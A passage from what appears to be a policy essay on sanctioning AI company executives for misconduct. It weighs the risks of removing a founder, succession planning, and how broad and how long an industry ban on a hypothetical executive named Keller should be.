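Investors and employees may believe that only the founder can run the company. Tesla's shares fell sharply when the SEC tried to bar Musk, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman. A removal that drove away the engineers who understood a dangerous model could leave the public less safe.

A firm's dependence on its founder is a weak reason to rule out removal, because founders can also fall ill or die without warning, and the firm has strong reason to plan for their absence anyway. A regulator could require each firm to name a temporary chief executive in advance and decide who would look after its most dangerous systems. A suspension would also give the board some idea of how the firm manages without the founder before anyone decides whether to make the removal permanent.

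An industry-wide ban would stop Keller from starting a new frontier firm with the departing staff. The staff have done nothing wrong, so they should remain free to work elsewhere.

### How severe should a ban be?

Bankers face a similarly broad ban, but there are far fewer frontier AI firms than banks. A researcher who has spent a career training the largest models might lose nearly every potential employer for that work if barred from five companies. If the ban covered only frontier companies, the researcher could still teach or join a smaller firm, but their skills would be out of date after a few years away.

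A court could match the ban to the misconduct. It might forbid Keller to run or control a frontier firm but let her work at one as a researcher, with no authority over releases. For someone who personally falsified results, a ban on safety work might matter more than a ban on management.

Most bans should also last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with permanent bans reserved for repeated or very serious deception. After five years Keller could apply to be chief executive again, but if her shares had been converted, she would need other shareholders' support to get the job.
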